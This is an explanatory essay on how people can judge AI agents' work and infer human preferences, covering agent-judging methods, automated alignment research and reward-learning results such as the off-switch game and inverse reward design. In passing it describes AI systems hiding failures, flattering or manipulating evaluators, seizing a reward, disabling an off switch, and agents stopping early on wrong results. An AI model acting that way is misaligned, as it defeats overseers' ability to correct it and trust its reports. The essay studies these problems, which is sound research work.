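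In one example, two agents each rewrote a slow database query to run faster, but only one compared the results with those of the original query on the real database. Over 100 repeats, an ordinary judge picked the right attempt 12 times and declared a tie 88 times. The new method picked the right attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. It turned some ties into mistakes, but it still did better than breaking the ties by coin flip, which would have been right about 56 times.

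On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands, the method ranked the successful attempt above the failed one 78.3% of the time. Judging each attempt 16 times instead of once raised accuracy from 74.7% to only 77.5%, because repetition doesn't remove the judge's biases.

Kwok and colleagues applied the same method to robots. On 500 pairs of robot videos, it identified the attempt that had made more progress 87.4% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best model trained specially for robots. These results don't show that robots are easier to judge than code, because the two tests used different judging models, and the robot test compared attempts by progress while the coding test compared them by success.

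They also propose using the score to follow an agent's progress while it works. The rank correlation between the number of steps taken and the score was 0.848 in successful coding runs and 0.769 in failed ones. The score therefore climbs almost as steadily in failed runs, so someone watching it would often get little warning of failure.

### Inspecting how the agent worked

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A manager who reviews an employee's code may catch innocent mistakes but miss a bug the employee hid on purpose. The same review is more convincing when there is good evidence that the employee isn't hiding anything.

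An AI agent's log contains part of that evidence. In many of the failures that Zeng and colleagues examined, the log showed signs of the fault. One DeepSeek agent saw its program return "not a number" where the documentation specified 0. It accepted the result because the previous version's code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. A person who read that part of the log would have caught the mistake, and a monitor like the one the Qwen Team used in *The Verification Horizon* might have too. In the database example, too, the missing comparison was easier to see in the record of the work than in the finished query.

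How closely someone needs to watch an agent depends on the model. Zeng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned a failing check or missing feature in 68% of its failed steps and Claude Fable 5.1 in 52%, while the other seven models each did so in at most 37%. A good record with one model is therefore weak evidence about another.

### Why research is the hardest case

Research often ends in a conclusion, and a wrong one may cause no visible trouble for years. To judge it, other people usually have to check how the researcher reached it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues examined whether people can do this for 24 AI research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026). About 20 of the systems come with published code, but only about nine come with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run, and only about nine come with any account of how the developers checked that a finding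 was new. Without such records, a reader can't tell whether a result came from the first attempt or was the best of a hundred.

Nine of the systems run in a closed loop, using the results of one experiment to choose the next. In seven of them, the check inside the loop is only a mechanical rerun. Only one system has a check that outside evidence has validated, and it predates language-model agents. These figures are rough because the sample is small and the people who classified the systems disagreed more about novelty checks than about published code. Ding and colleagues also point to successes such as FunSearch, which found new mathematical results by keeping only programs that an automatic evaluator could run and score.

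In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute consider research without such an evaluator. They examine the plan to have AI agents do the research needed to make later, more powerful systems safe. They assume that the agents aren't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal), but argue that the research could still produce a convincing and badly wrong estimate of how safe the next system is.

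Their argument rests on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which humans judge in systematically flawed ways. One such task is deciding what can be learned about a dangerous model from an experiment on a weaker, safer one, since nobody can safely test the dangerous one where it could do serious harm. Another is combining many findings that may all be wrong for the same reason.

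A small calculation shows how much the second task matters. Suppose five studies all suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five mislead is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose the studies share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that all five mislead if it is. This accounts for half of each study's 20%. The chance that all five mislead is then about 10%, over 300 times as high, even though each study is as reliable as before.

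Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect such errors to be worse when AI agents do the research. Agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes, and they may produce far more studies than anybody can compare. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Some of the remaining errors will be ones that people rarely make and so don't look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can see what the test is for. Eventually, the agents' arguments may become too difficult for people to follow.

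Science usually recovers from errors like these, because later work exposes them. Most physicists believed in the luminiferous ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research can't rely on this, since an estimate that is too optimistic could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anybody finds the mistake. They think researchers could either train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, or break the hard tasks into parts that people can judge. Neither approach yet handles shared errors well.

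The paper offers an argument and doesn't measure whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research. The programming half of Wen and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the point about approval, because evaluators passed more of the model's faulty programs after it was trained than before. The claim that later work can't correct the mistakes also depends on the first serious mistake being disastrous. As long as AI systems are too weak to cause a disaster, researchers can still learn from how they behave after release.

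METR's November tests included research tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and didn't find any of the results useful. This is mildly encouraging about supervision, because the staff could tell that the work wasn't good enough.

### Whether people can just wait for failure

Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues about much of this research. Carlsmith's April 2025 essay sorts research by how people can check it. Some work has a number to improve, such as how often a model cheats. Other work, which Carlsmith calls normal science, produces ideas that experiments or mathematics can test. Conceptual research deals with questions that experiments and mathematics can do little to settle. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science here because physicists could test its predictions.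 Carlsmith expects much alignment research to resemble normal science, which people have a good record of judging, and worries more about the conceptual part.

Carlsmith also takes some comfort from how common the problem is. Companies will want AI systems to devise business strategies and look for cancer treatments, so they have good reason to find better ways to evaluate work that is hard to judge. A strategy eventually makes or loses money, but Carlsmith thinks training on such results would be difficult because they are few and slow to arrive.

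The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disagreed with both parts of this in the comments under *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He thinks work is only rarely hard to evaluate, mainly when failure is distant and catastrophic, as in bridge design. He puts alignment research in that group. But if an agent cheats on its tests, people notice that the code doesn't work, and if a company hires a bad head of marketing, it notices that it has no new customers.

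Carlsmith asked whether Byrnes meant that almost everything is "evaluable via waiting for it to fail". Byrnes replied instead that almost any problem is solvable if a capable agent wants a reward and a person withholds it until they are quite sure that things have turned out well.

Byrnes also denies that an agent needs to train on many long outcomes, since people went to the moon without practising on earlier moon landings. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes describes giving an AI system $100,000 and promising it a reward if its owner can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. The owner waits another year before giving the reward, while lawyers and accountants look for anything illegal or underhand. Byrnes calls this a terrible plan, because a sufficiently capable system would try to seize control of the reward, and uses the example only to show that, until then, someone with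 no special skill at judging AI work could get a great deal of it done.

In reply, Carlsmith accepted that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but wanted an explanation of what makes work easy to verify, and counted experiments and formal methods among the most important factors. He also granted that if today's methods can't automate sophisticated work at all, the essay's assumptions might not hold for whatever methods replace them.

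Byrnes is right about large, obvious failures, but much bad work never fails that way. The developers in METR's first trial finished their tasks and believed that AI had saved them time, when it had slowed them down. A marketing plan that brings in 10% fewer customers than a better one would have looks like a success. Another commenter under the essay pointed out a similar problem with research. People can usually check a model's claim that a paper is missing an important idea, but they have nothing to check when the model finds nothing missing.

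Byrnes has a stronger case on training, although *Reward button alignment* is about a hypothetical AI system that learns as a brain does, and today's language models may need far more examples than such a system would. The small model that Yao and colleagues trained on unfinished attempts did at least as well on complete tasks as the one trained on real outcomes. This is slight evidence that training doesn't always have to wait until a task is finished.

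Even if an agent can learn a long task without seeing many outcomes, its owner needs outcomes to find out how reliable it is. An agent that succeeds in its only attempt could have a success rate as low as 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To tell a 50% success rate from an 80% one on the billion-dollar task, the owner would need 72 attempts and $7.2 million. Running the attempts at the same time would be faster, but the agents might compete for the same customers, and then the results would not be independent.

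## Which lessons from robots still hold

A successful robot experiment shows that a method inferred a useful reward function and that the researchers could tell that it had. Visible success, short horizons and easy checks may have helped the method, the researchers or both. Anyone who wants to apply the result to advice, code or long agentic work can ask three questions to find out which.

1. What does the result claim? The 2017 cup study, for example, concerned assigned goals, not private wishes.
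2. Which of the three properties did the method itself use, and which did only the experimenters use to confirm the result? Learning from pushes requires a person who can see the arm going wrong while there is still time to push it. The ideal trajectory, which the researchers compared with the arm's actual one, had no effect on the learning.
3. What would do the same job in the new task? It might be a test suite, a proof checker, a simulated outcome or an expert with a free afternoon. Sometimes there is nothing.

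If a method that worked on robots relied on a property that the new task lacks, such as visible outcomes, it will probably fail there, and the developer needs a different method. If only the experimenters relied on that property, to measure results, the method may work as well as before, but nobody will know whether it does until the developer finds a better way to measure it.

### A few comparisons or corrections are enough

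In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues had a program choose which two trajectories to show a person, so that each answer would rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. In simulated driving, this method found the right reward function faster than methods that chose questions less selectively.

Working out the best question takes time, and the person has to wait, so Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) prepared ten questions at once in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. In one version, the program starts with half a million possible questions and keeps the 200 most informative. It then finds the two that are most alike, drops the less informative one, and repeats until ten remain. The person waits less but may have to answer more questions, because the program chooses all ten before it has the answer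 to any of them. In the worst case their theorem allows, batches of ten need ten times as many questions as choosing them one at a time.

The person has to answer few questions mainly because the list of features is short. As *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) notes, one comparison provides only one bit of information, so at best it halves the number of candidates. If each feature's weight can take ten values, three features allow 1,000 reward functions, and the person must answer at least 10 questions. Thirty features require at least 100. If the person picks the wrong trajectory 10% of the time, each answer provides about 0.53 bits, and the minimums rise to 19 and 188.

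That growth is manageable, but somebody still has to list the features. Bıyık and Sadigh assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features they had chosen. In their simulations they also made up the true weights, but they used them only to check the result, and the program had no access to them.

The method needs a person who can tell which of two clips is better. In a short driving clip, nearly everything that matters is on the screen. Carroll (2018), in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, doubts that comparisons will scale to complex tasks with long horizons, because each clip has to be long enough to include the long-term goal and clear enough for a person to interpret. A push usually contains more information than a comparison because it has a direction, but the person has to see the mistake even sooner.

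For advice, the natural replacement is to show people two outcomes instead of two answers, as in hindsight feedback. Choosing informative questions should still save effort, and so should asking for comparisons instead of scores. People have trouble scoring a robot's behaviour reliably, according to *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), and would probably find it no easier to score a career. But the claim that a few answers are enough doesn't carry over, because it was about short lists of features.

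### Modelling people as noisily rational

The noisily rational model assumes that people usually choose what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how much depends on this assumption. It describes a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer trying to learn R sees only the behaviour, p(R).

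Take somebody who always carries coffee the long way round a laptop. At least three pairs fit.

- The person wants the laptop to stay dry and plans well.
- The person wants to soak the laptop and plans perfectly badly, always choosing the worst action by their own standards.
- The person wants nothing at all and just has a habit of walking that way.

All three predict everything the person will ever do, in this kitchen or any other, so watching for longer can't show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Without further assumptions, a robot that tries to help can't rule out a regret at least half as large as the worst possible.

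Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when they have too many, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward turns the first explanation of the coffee-carrier into the second and barely lengthens the program. The habit explanation is probably simpler than the truth, because a true account of a person has to include details such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true account is more complex but don't prove it. Their results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody knows how to define exactly.

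They conclude that the task needs "normative assumptions", not that it is hopeless. These are assumptions about what people want or how they reason that observation can't supply, and noisy rationality is one of them. Robot researchers could safely make it because they would soon have noticed if it was badly wrong. For example, a robot that had inferred that a person wanted the laptop soaked would have poured coffee on it. Although the method itself doesn't use visible success here, the experimenters relied on it to know that their assumption was good enough.

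The exact amount of noise a robot assumes in a person's choices often matters little. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a repeated game in which a person gives orders and a robot infers the weights behind them. If the robot acts on the single most likely set of weights, a wrong value of β, the parameter for this noise, doesn't change what it does. The error only rescales the weights, for example from (2, 1) to (4, 2), so the same action remains best. If the robot instead averages over all its hypotheses, a wrong β can change its action.

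Systematic mistakes are more serious. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that a wrong model of how people behave almost always leads to a wrong reward function. They also cite a proof that even a tiny error in the model can cause an almost unlimited error in the reward when actions vary continuously.

People have little time to be systematically irrational during a 15-second movement, but plenty over a few weeks. In a post in the Alignment Forum's value learning series, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task that matters to her and leaves it until the last day. They ran two programs on her behaviour. The first assumed that she was rational apart from random noise, and after six days it gave a very high probability that she didn't care about the task. The second allowed for her giving too much weight to the present, and it never gave a high probability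 that she didn't care.

Long plans make it hard to infer what people want from what they do, even when they carry out the plans perfectly. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does 99 days of boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A program that models the person as enjoying boring work will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A program that models the plan but gets a few details wrong, and so mispredicts two days, will predict only 98. Anyone who chose the more accurate program would get the first one, which would wrongly predict that the person would carry on with the boring work even after a shortcut to the goal appeared.

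Most records of human behaviour make this harder because they are short snapshots of many people rather than long histories of one person. Online records are also incomplete, and may show a student reading course notes for months but not the exam and the job that followed.

Steinhardt and Evans find it reasonable to object that the details would reveal the plan, since people studying for an exam read differently from people reading for pleasure. They reply that researchers had similarly expected grammar to help programs predict text, but programs that ignored it did better than programs built around it. Today's language models have no grammar built in either, yet they can follow an argument through a whole book, so prediction alone can sometimes uncover long-range structure.

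Better prediction wouldn't settle what a person values. Steinhardt and Evans also describe Bob, who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, but most people who know about addiction would say it is false. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, add that behaviour alone doesn't reveal people's reasons or the norms they are following. Their example is a simulated shopper who can buy a trinket for $30 or steal it. The trinket is worth $60 to the shopper, and the penalty for getting caught is 100. Stealing is the better option for the shopper if the risk of getting caught is below 30%, and a program that infers its goals from such a shopper will learn to steal.

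Schwarzer and colleagues avoid assuming a planner. They collect examples of behaviour from tasks where the reward is already known and train a network to infer the reward from the behaviour. This worked well in simulated robot tasks, even with very poor demonstrations, as long as the new behaviour came from the same source as the training examples. But open-ended tasks lack known rewards, because nobody can assign a volunteer a set of values and record their behaviour for the next 40 years.

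Noisy rationality remains a reasonable approximation of how people make quick choices between things they can see, but it is a poor guide to what someone wants from a career, a long project or anything else they pursue through months of unpleasant work.

### Uncertainty as a reason to ask and defer

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats a person and a robot as two players in a game. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function at the start. Both therefore gain when the robot learns what the person wants, which gives the person a reason to teach it.

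In one of their examples, the players make office supplies. The person makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Say a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Someone who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot could tell only that the person preferred paperclips, so it would make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot can infer that the preference is weak and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are then worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

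This works only if the robot knows the person is teaching. In a related game, Hadfield-Menell found that such signals can lead to arbitrarily bad results if the robot interprets them by a different rule from the one the person uses. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solves larger games, including a cooking task where the person teaches by waiting instead of picking up an ingredient that could mislead the robot. It describes real-world problems as still far out of reach.

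Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply the idea to supervision. A robot can carry out an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or presses the off switch. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

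E is the expected value by the robot's own estimate, and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The first term is the expected value of waiting, and the second is that of the better option between acting and switching off. A person who never makes a mistake allows every good action and stops every bad one, so Δ is never negative. It is positive if, by the robot's estimate, the action could be either good or bad.

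For example, let the robot estimate a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −10.

- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.
- Waiting for a person who is always right is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the person stops the bad action.
- Waiting for a person who is wrong 20% of the time is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 10 = 5.
- Waiting for a person who is wrong 40% of the time is worth 0.7 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.

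A robot that is 70% sure its action is good should wait for a person only if that person is wrong less than 30% of the time. If the robot is 95% sure, the person must be wrong less than 5% of the time. The paper's example of someone the robot shouldn't wait for is a toddler alone in a self-driving car.

A designer could make the robot less certain than the evidence justifies so that it waits more often, but this would make it less useful. In the paper's simulations, the loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions the robot had to choose from. The game also leaves out other sources of information. If the robot had one, it might do better to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

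This work used theorems and small simulations, not physical robots, so doubts about robot evidence hardly affect its results. But the argument depends heavily on visibility, because it assumes that the person at the switch has a good idea of what the action is worth before it happens. The students in the 2024 programming experiment misjudged about 46% of the trained model's programs. By the calculation above, a system that was 70% sure of its program would have no reason to wait for their verdict.

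Designers might still want it to wait, since the 70% could be wrong. But they would have to build in deference as a rule, because the argument no longer provides a reason to defer. They would also have to add the uncertainty themselves, since an ordinary RLHF reward model gives each answer a single score rather than a range of possible scores.

Milli and colleagues also found that, in simulations, a robot whose list of features was too short obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often and still eventually did as well as possible. They conclude that it is much safer to include too many features than too few.

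### Reading a stated reward as evidence

When a designer writes a reward function by hand, the obvious approach is to have the robot maximise it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, instead treat it as evidence about what the designer wanted, and they interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

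V is how much true reward the robot would get if it followed the stated reward in the environment where the designer developed that reward. The noisily rational model applies again, but the designer is now choosing among reward functions. The designer probably picked one that worked well in the development environment, but the choice is no evidence of how well it works in environments the designer never considered.

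The paper's test world is a grid called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt to grass, and writes a reward function for a map with no lava. The robot then has to cross a map that is 5% lava. Since lava never affected the robot's behaviour on the first map, the stated reward fits equally well with lava being terrible, harmless or wonderful.

Suppose these possibilities are worth −10, 0 and 10 points, all equally likely, and that a short cut across one square of lava saves 4 points' worth of time. Lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward will take the short cut. A robot that plans for the worst case will go round, because the short cut could score −10 + 4 = −6 and going round scores 0. The robot therefore has to be cautious about the uncertainty as well as recognise it.

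Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the cautious robot avoided lava much better than one that took the reward literally. In another version, two sensors always gave matching readings on the first map, but on the second map one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised. It also avoided lava when it had only 50 raw measurements for each square and nobody had defined a feature for lava. Both robots did worse when the stated reward depended on a classifier that had already labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make, because it had to find a reward that matched the behaviour on the labelled map and work out how uncertain to be about it.

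The same caution would make the robot avoid a pot of gold if the designer had never mentioned gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea with an example about booking flights. The program has already learned that Alice dislikes stopovers, but not whether she minds flying overnight. It asks her to choose between two simple reward functions that ignore stopovers, one leading to a $6 flight and the other to an $8 flight. She picks the second, and the program infers that she dislikes flying overnight.

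The method requires that the designer, but no one else, be able to see success during development, because a stated reward is good evidence only if the designer could tell that it worked there. The experimenters also used the true reward to count how often the robot drove into lava. When the robot meets something new, it needs neither the true reward nor a designer who can see success, so this lesson is easier to transfer than most.

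A test suite is also a stated reward. A programmer who tests a subscription function only on ordinary dates hasn't told the system what to do on 29 February. The system should treat that date as the cautious robot treats lava, and ask what the company wants instead of returning any answer that passes the tests. To do this, it has to know or guess which situations the programmer had in mind. Lavaland's robot knew its development map exactly, but a chatbot gets no such map with a user's request. Carroll adds that in a task as complex as running an economy, people may be unable to write a reward that works even in one setting without a simulator to try it in.

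### Fixing errors by watching and correcting

This method depends on all three properties, because the person has to see the error, see it soon, and be able to try again with little effort. Even on a robot, a correction can cause new errors. According to *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), someone who pushes an arm to change one thing may accidentally change another. If the program treats every part of the push as intentional, the person has to push again to undo what it wrongly learned. Allowing each push to change only one feature protected the weights that were already right, but in a task where just one feature was wrong, the program learned that feature more slowly.

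Suppose a reward function has three wrong weights, and each correction fixes one but has a 40% chance of making another weight wrong. A person who can see every error will need 3 / (1 − 0.4) = 5 corrections on average, but a person who can see only the original three will stop after three corrections and leave an average of 1.2 new errors. Similarly, a developer who makes a chatbot more cheerful and then checks only its tone will miss any errors the change caused elsewhere.

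A programmer can rerun every old test after each correction. This is an excellent substitute for watching a robot, because the tests will expose most damage to anything that used to work. A message the next day is enough to check advice about a dripping tap. On a long project with milestones, people can correct errors between steps. But checking the result and then correcting errors doesn't work for advice whose results take decades, or for decisions that nobody can repeat, such as whether to release a dangerous system.

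### Whether failures carry over better than successes

There is some reason to give a method's failures on robots more weight than its successes when predicting how it will do in advice. A single failure is enough to show that a method isn't generally reliable, while a success may depend on conditions that the new task lacks. People are also less likely to notice and correct a failure in advice, where hardly anyone can see the outcome, than on a robot, where everyone can.

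A lesson from robotics applies to a new task only if the cause of the original failure is also present there. Armstrong and Mindermann's result carries over because it applies to anything that learns from behaviour alone. The simulated robot that moved a spoon behind a patient's head failed because its training data contained almost no examples of a spoon going past the mouth. Reward models for language also learn from limited examples, so they can fail in the same way, although the robot experiment can't show how often. But when a robot ignores a bystander because no programmer listed bystanders as a feature, the lesson doesn't carry over, because language models don't depend on a short list of features written by programmers.

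The best reply on behalf of language models is that they have much more to draw on than the program in the cup study, which had only two features in each task. A language model has learned from an enormous number of descriptions of what people want, regret and put up with, including explanations of why somebody might work through 99 boring days or fail to give up smoking. Like a friend, it may need only a hint to work out what a person means. Some robot researchers already use this knowledge, as when GPT-5.2 removed forks from a list of things people might want a robot to avoid.

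Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion partly supports the reply. They observe that people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, and infer that people must share normative assumptions. A model trained on people's writing could learn those assumptions without anyone stating them. Strictly speaking, the theorem still applies, because writing is behaviour too. The sentence "I wish I could stop smoking" is evidence of a wish only if people mostly mean what they write, but that assumption is far easier to accept than a formula for how people choose.

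The reply deals well with failures caused by ignorance, but it does little about a system that has the relevant knowledge and gets a higher reward for doing something else. The chatbots that sided with users in their quarrels had presumably been trained on plenty of text about the dangers of flattery. General knowledge also isn't enough to determine what one particular person wants, such as how close a cup may come to their laptop. A model may predict that better than the old robots did, but people still need a way to find out when its prediction is wrong.

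### Differences that may matter more than visibility

Robot experiments differ from advice and long agentic work in other ways, and these differences may cause some of the problems that people blame on hard-to-check outcomes.

One lesson that still holds is that people care about many things. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives general conditions under which a system that maximises any fixed, incomplete description of someone's preferences will cause arbitrarily large losses, because the things people want compete for the same resources. If an assistant plans someone's week to maximise work done and money saved, it will take the time from sleep and friends, since neither counts towards its score. The person will soon notice the loss, but it happens anyway because the description was incomplete.

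The system's capability also matters. Hadfield-Menell expects more capable systems to do more damage with a faulty goal, because people will give them more important jobs and because they will be better at exploiting the fault. Suppose one plan in 10,000 gets a very high score through a flaw in the reward function. A system that considers 100 plans has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan, while a system that considers 100,000 is almost certain to find one and will choose it. Reward functions that worked well on the slow, simple robots of 2017 may therefore fail on a stronger system, even if the task is the same and everyone can see the result.

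The system may also influence the person who judges it. A robot arm can block a camera, but it can't talk anyone into liking the result the way a chatbot can. Ratings can also reward a chatbot for hiding its failures. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining manipulation as pushing people into situations where they act badly by the standard of their own reward function. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is useful to the robot because it reveals what the action is worth, but it reveals much less if the robot has already persuaded the person.

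Visibility mattered a great deal in the experiment with the television-shop chatbot, which gives some idea of how it compares with these differences. Each product had only eight features, and the chatbot was a small model, but training on immediate ratings still taught it to mislead customers. The failure therefore did not require a long list of features or a powerful system, and showing the evaluator the simulated outcome was enough to reverse it.

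That remedy works only while the customer's requirement stays fixed, and advice can change what people want. Influence is probably the most serious of the three differences because it can corrupt the judgement that all the other checks rely on. Capability matters most when the checks are weak, because a sound proof checker rejects every false proof, however capable the system is and however many proofs it tries. The number of features probably matters less for language models than it did for robots because of what the models already know.

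The table applies the three questions to each lesson. The verdicts are for advice, code and long agentic work.

| Lesson | What the method relies on | What only the experimenters used | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few comparisons or corrections are enough | Clips that show everything that matters, and a short list of features | Invented true weights | Choosing informative questions still helps, but a few answers won't be enough |
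| People are noisily rational | Mistakes that are mostly random, as in quick choices | Visible results that would expose a bad assumption | Holds for quick, clear choices and fails for long plans |
| Uncertainty makes a system ask and defer | A person who can judge an action before it happens | Nothing, since the results are mathematical | The logic holds, but the incentive disappears if the person is wrong too often |
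| A stated reward is evidence of what its author meant | Visible success during development, in a known setting | The true reward | Holds best of the five, if the system can tell which situations the author had in mind |
| People can fix errors by watching and correcting | All three properties | An assigned goal to measure against | Holds for well-tested code and advice with quick results, and fails for slow or unrepeatable outcomes |
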